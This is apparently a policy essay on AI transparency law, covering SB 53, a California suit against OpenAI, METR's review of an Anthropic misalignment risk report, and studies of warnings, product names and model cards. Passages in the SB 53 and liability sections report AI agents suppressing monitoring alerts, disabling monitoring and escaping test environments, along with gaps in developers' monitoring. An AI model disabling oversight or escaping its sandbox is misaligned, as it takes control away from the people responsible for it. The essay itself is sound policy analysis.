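Calling 70.3% the real score and dismissing the other as a trick would be just as misleading. The adapted setup shows what the model can do with suitable software, and a customer whose product includes equivalent software may reasonably care more about that score. Even the lower score is far above the under 1% recorded eight months earlier. The honest course is to publish both scores and explain in a sentence how the setups differ.

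### A conclusion that is probably right but poorly supported

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it didn't intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If those methods would miss a higher risk, their failure to find one is poor evidence of safety.

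METR and Anthropic also differed on why the risk was low. METR attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reason affects how long the claim will stay true, because good safeguards might keep working on the next model, but limited capabilities protect people only until Anthropic builds a more capable one. It would be more useful to say "the risk is low because our models can't yet do much harm" than "the risk is low", because readers would then know to reconsider the claim when the models become more capable.

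METR saw examples that were withheld from the published version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 allows developers to redact their safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, among other things. Some redactions are sensible, because a detailed list of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. But redactions can leave the public with too favourable a picture even if every published sentence is true, so it helps if an outsider can read the full version and say publicly whether it is less reassuring.

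Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this. It had also given METR an unredacted copy of an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a February version and a revised March version, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

SB 53 would probably not make Anthropic's claim unlawful, because the outside reviewer agreed with the conclusion and Anthropic could argue that it made the claim reasonably and in good faith. Advertising law is stricter, since it requires a company to have good enough evidence before it makes a claim. California could bring SB 53 closer to that standard by requiring developers to state how confident they are in each conclusion about risk and what result would have changed their minds.

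### Whether liability makes developers say less

Suits like Bonta's may discourage developers from describing their precautions. OpenAI was sued partly because it had described its own, and a competitor that had never mentioned its sandboxes would be harder to accuse of deception.

The state has also drawn on OpenAI's later disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company lawyer could easily conclude that publishing either was a mistake.

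The usual reply is that developers can't legally stay silent when disclosure is mandatory. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't respond to the OpenAI suit by dropping either. A rule that covers every large developer also protects the candid ones, because a company that reports ten escapes looks less reckless when its rivals have to report theirs.

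This reply works only for the subjects the law names. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how often its agents escape during tests, so a company that publishes this number could stop at any time. The law also can't do much about vagueness, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

After Bonta opened his investigation, OpenAI made both of the disclosures he later used, so the threat of a suit didn't stop it from sharing information. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is true, the company was more open when it could choose what to reveal.

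California could reduce the conflict by treating assurances and admissions differently. A company should be held accountable for promises of constant oversight that it makes to win customers' trust, but should get some protection when it promptly reports an escape it could have hidden, much as SB 53 already protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The legislature could then extend the incident-reporting duty to cover every serious escape from a test environment, even if no one was hurt, and penalise developers that keep one secret.

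## Experiments on whether names, warnings and documentation change behaviour

California is suing OpenAI partly over statements that allegedly misled the public, but the case won't establish how many people acted on them. Researchers can study such effects more directly by showing different groups different wording and comparing what they then believe and do. They have tested product names and warnings this way and, to a lesser extent, documentation.

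### "Autopilot" and its rivals

Buyers may see a product's name without ever reading its manual. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, surveyed drivers about the names of five driver-assistance systems. All five could steer and control speed, but drivers still had to pay attention. The telephone survey, described in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), reached a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each about two of the names, picked at random. The interviewers didn't mention the makes of car or explain what the systems did.

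IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about Tesla's Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other systems, which were Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

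Each respondent heard a randomly chosen name, so the gap is unlikely to mean that the Autopilot group contained more reckless people. But Autopilot was probably the most famous of the five names, so some answers may have reflected news about Tesla more than the word itself. The survey also measured beliefs rather than behaviour, and someone who thinks it is safe to let go of the wheel may still hold on to it. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system.

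Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". In March 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged drove under a lorry in Florida, killing its driver. The car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The crash shows that accurate instructions don't guarantee safe use, though one case can't establish that the name was to blame.

Another IIHS study tested whether drivers understood the dashboard display of a Mercedes with similar features. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel, and half first had a short lesson on the icons. Many of those who had the lesson could tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane, while most of the others struggled. The lesson did much less to teach people the system's limits. Even those who had it often couldn't explain why lane-keeping had stopped, and most people in both groups were confused when a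 vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect.

California acted against Tesla's product names without waiting for better evidence of their effect on driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations in November 2023. Tesla then stopped using the phrase "full self-driving capability", as Fox Business reports in *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found that the name Autopilot was misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

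The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. In December 2025 the department accepted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and added the word "supervised" to Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department decided that these changes were enough and did not suspend sales, according to Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

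The threat of a suspension therefore changed Tesla's marketing, more than two years after the accusations. Whether the new marketing changed how people drive is unknown, though Tesla may have the data to find out, because its cars can detect hands on the wheel.

### Describing a model as a machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in November 2024 with 470 American adults. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video were more inclined to credit the models with mental capacities such as having intentions.

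The researchers repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, who also answered factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again changed beliefs, but none of the videos significantly changed how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

The tools video comes closest to a purpose statement, because it emphasised the tasks that language models are suited to. Its viewers agreed with Theta 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw no video. The machines video had a more useful effect, as its viewers agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have made people more sceptical when an answer gave them a reason to be.

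A general video about language models can't show people whether a particular model is good at their task. *Transparent Conversational Agents* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025) tested more specific information. In the study, 52 people each held three spoken conversations with a program that recommends recipes. After misunderstanding a request, one version of the program explained what it could do, while the other only asked the person to repeat the request.

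People spoke at greater length to the version that explained itself, but they didn't understand its abilities any better. Both groups learned what it could do by using it. Trial and error works well for a recipe program, where failures are obvious and do no harm, but badly for a chatbot that invents one court case in fifty. The user may see dozens of good answers before the first bad one, and may not recognise it.

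### Warnings beside an answer

Chatbots now rarely include medical disclaimers in their answers. How much this matters depends on whether the disclaimers helped people. A warning can make people trust a model less without making them better at deciding when to trust it. Someone who ignores all of a chatbot's advice avoids its mistakes but also misses its good advice. A useful warning would lead people to reject more of the bad advice while still following the good.

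Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They gave 400 crowdworkers two difficult logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and chose at random which to show.

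One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the whole context. A third saw the advice with highlights on words the model had been uncertain about. A fourth saw the explanation without the answer and had to work the answer out from it. The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

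| Version of the advice | People followed good advice | People followed bad advice | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Without any addition, people followed bad advice almost as often as good advice. The disclaimer seems to have helped them tell the two apart, and was the only change that improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. Highlighting uncertain words made people rely less on bad advice, but they also appeared to follow less of the good advice.

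This is the best evidence that a plain warning can work, but it is fragile. The improvement in the ratio only just reached significance (p = 0.04) in an experiment with many comparisons. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars or the share of logic questions people finally got right. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears beside every answer. That is more likely with today's models, because they would get most such questions right and the warning would usually appear beside good advice.

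Other studies of general warnings have mostly found little effect. Metzger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 594 participants in advance that a chatbot might give faulty information. The warning didn't change how much participants trusted the chatbot, but an authoritative writing style made them trust it more.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the disclaimer that ChatGPT displays, which warns that it can make mistakes and tells people to check important information. In the study, 603 American adults read an article, which for most of them was a one-sided defence of trickle-down economics written with GPT-3.5. The article shifted people's opinions, and showing the disclaimer afterwards had no significant effect on those opinions or on trust in AI. A longer explanation of why AI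 text can be biased or false, shown before the article, did lower trust in AI, but the article still influenced people about as much.

In a second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers followed a similar article with a note that some of its arguments were misleading and that critics dispute the theory. The note modestly reduced the article's influence. When people read both the note and the general explanation, the researchers detected no influence. Spearing and colleagues deliberately made the articles misleading, so their results may not apply to an honest mistake in an otherwise good answer. The results do suggest that people need to know what is wrong with an answer, and the standard warning doesn't include that information.

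Warnings that vary with the answer look more promising. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed that people using ChatGPT were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with helpful sources. According to UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and uncertain wording can help them judge that accuracy better.

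To get this benefit, a developer needs its model to sound unsure when it is more likely to be wrong, rather than all the time, and needs test results to know whether it does. Publishing the model's error rate on a specific task would give users similar information before they ask, though these experiments didn't test that.

The newest study of health advice is harder to interpret. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven of the chatbot's answers included a disclaimer. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for those seven, and from 41% to nearly 90% for the other eight. The study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer, because the researchers didn't vary it separately from the accuracy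 of the advice and everyone saw the conversations in the same order.

### Datasheets, model cards and the people who read them

Engineers choosing a dataset or model have more time to read than someone asking a chatbot about chest pain, and their decisions affect many users. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) noted that nobody yet knew whether the documents and tools meant to help engineers with ethical problems would do so.

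In an experiment published in 2021, Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud as they used a dataset, chosen for its ethical flaws, to solve a problem. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for. These engineers opened the datasheet, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one.

This is encouraging because it shows that documentation can affect what engineers notice while they work. But the sample was small, and an engineer who mentions a problem to a researcher may not fix it under a deadline. The engineers also received the datasheet with the task, whereas at work they might have to find it themselves.

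Research on model cards has relied more on what readers say about them. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people while they tried different versions of a card. The participants included analysts who use language models without formal training in machine learning. Ordinary cards are written mainly for specialists, and the interactive versions let these analysts explore a model. The interviews can help a developer design a clearer card, but the researchers didn't measure whether the cards led anyone to choose a more suitable model. The Hugging Face experiment, in which researchers added cards and counted downloads, couldn't show this either.

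Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies of how people used them in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology. They describe several ways documentation could help, such as informing people about risks and making developers think about ethical problems. They also found that the people who have to write it often lack time and incentives, and that the work fits poorly with the rest of their job.

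These obstacles are a reason to interpret null results carefully. If a company's engineers fill in a form the night before release and nobody reads it, a study might find that documentation has no effect when the company never properly tried it. But a law that requires documentation will produce many such forms, so the result would still be relevant to regulators.

### Drugs that doctors prescribe off-label

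Medicine has used specific, tested purpose statements for much longer. An American drug company must show that a drug is safe and effective for a particular condition before selling it, and the approved label names that condition. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for something else, which is called off-label prescribing.

Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that are not on the label. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the uses of 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that nearly three quarters of those uses had little or no scientific support. Doctors are trained professionals and their patients can sue them, so it would be surprising if chatbot users kept more closely to a list of intended uses.

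Off-label prescribing can be reasonable. Companies often test drugs only on adults, which leaves doctors who treat children with few approved options. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec and found that side effects led doctors to stop a drug more often with off-label use (19.7 times per 10,000 months of treatment) than with approved use (12.5). But when strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was only 13.2. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so those taking drugs off-label may have differed in other ways. Still, the extra harm seems to have come mainly from uses without good evidence rather than from off-label use in general.

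Drug companies face tighter limits than doctors because they generally may not promote unapproved uses. Some American teaching hospitals also restricted visits from drug-company sales representatives. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2014) found that doctors at these hospitals then prescribed fewer antidepressants and antipsychotics off-label to children. The drugs' labels hadn't changed, so reduced marketing is the more likely explanation.

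This suggests that a lot of unlisted use would continue even if an AI model had a purpose statement, and that the statement might have more effect if it also limited what salespeople could promise.

### What the studies measured

Only some of these experiments recorded behaviour, and those used short, artificial tasks. Several also used models that are now old, or answers the researchers had prepared in advance.

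| Study | Beliefs or intentions | Behaviour | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh | What drivers thought was safe | None | Names of car systems only |
| Chen and colleagues | Mental capacities of language models | Answers to factual questions | Prepared answers from "Theta" |
| Reimann and colleagues | Understanding of the program's abilities | What people said to it | Recipe program, reworded by GPT-4o-mini |
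| Bo and colleagues | Confidence | Whether people changed their answers | Prepared advice from GPT-4o |
| Spearing and colleagues | Trust, and opinions on economics | None | Articles written with GPT-3.5 |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Whether people would seek a second opinion | None | Prepared conversations |
| Boyd | Views on ethical problems | What engineers read and mentioned | A dataset, with no chatbot |

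The age of a model matters less when researchers control which answers are wrong, because they are testing how people react to errors. It matters more for predicting results in practice. When half the answers are wrong, as in Theta's case, people have many chances to benefit from suspicion, but with a model that is wrong once in a hundred answers, the same suspicion would mostly slow them down.

### The missing experiment

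None of these researchers compared real deployments with and without a specific, tested purpose statement. Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to small law firms. It has found that the assistant summarises contracts well but gets one citation in eight wrong when asked for precedents. The company could divide its new customers at random into three groups and give them all the same assistant with different documentation:

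- a short description of the product and the usual reminder that AI can make mistakes
- a longer statement that the assistant supports many kinds of legal work and that lawyers should check its output
- a statement of the same length that names both tasks, gives the error rate for each and tells lawyers to look up precedents in a court database

The second group tests whether any improvement comes from the specific information or just from having more to read. The company should put the text wherever a proposed law would require it, because a pop-up before every request would be a different and probably stronger measure.

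After six months, when the novelty of any warning has worn off, independent lawyers would count the uncaught errors in a random sample of finished documents, without knowing which group each document came from. The company's records would show how often each firm used the assistant for contracts and for precedents. Researchers need both measures, because a firm that stopped using the assistant would also have fewer AI errors.

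The experiment would need to be fairly large. If 10% of documents normally contain an uncaught error, researchers would need about 1,350 documents per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%. Documents from the same firm tend to be similar, which could roughly double that number. Researchers could then collect 20 documents from each of about 130 firms per group, or roughly 400 firms in all.

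The result would support the requirement if firms with the specific statement let through fewer wrong citations than the other two groups and still used the assistant for contracts. If they did no better than the firms with the vague statement, there would be little reason to expect a notice to prevent mistaken use. If they used the assistant less for both tasks, the statement would have made lawyers more cautious without helping them judge where they needed to be.

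This design would miss any benefit that comes from forcing developers to test their products and fix what they find, because all three groups would use a model that the company had already tested. That might be the main way a requirement works. To measure it, a regulator could phase the requirement in and choose at random which developers must comply first. Outside testers would then compare those developers' products with the others' on the jobs their makers advertise. They could also count how many advertised claims had evidence behind them.

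American hospitals may soon provide a rougher comparison. Once the model card requirement for their software ends, some vendors may keep publishing test results while others stop. Researchers could follow both groups, although the vendors that keep publishing may be the ones with better products.

If the first developers required to comply released better products, but the law firms' error rates didn't change, regulators would have a good case for compulsory testing and a weak one for relying on notices to users. If both experiments were large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement and neither found one, that would count heavily against the requirement.
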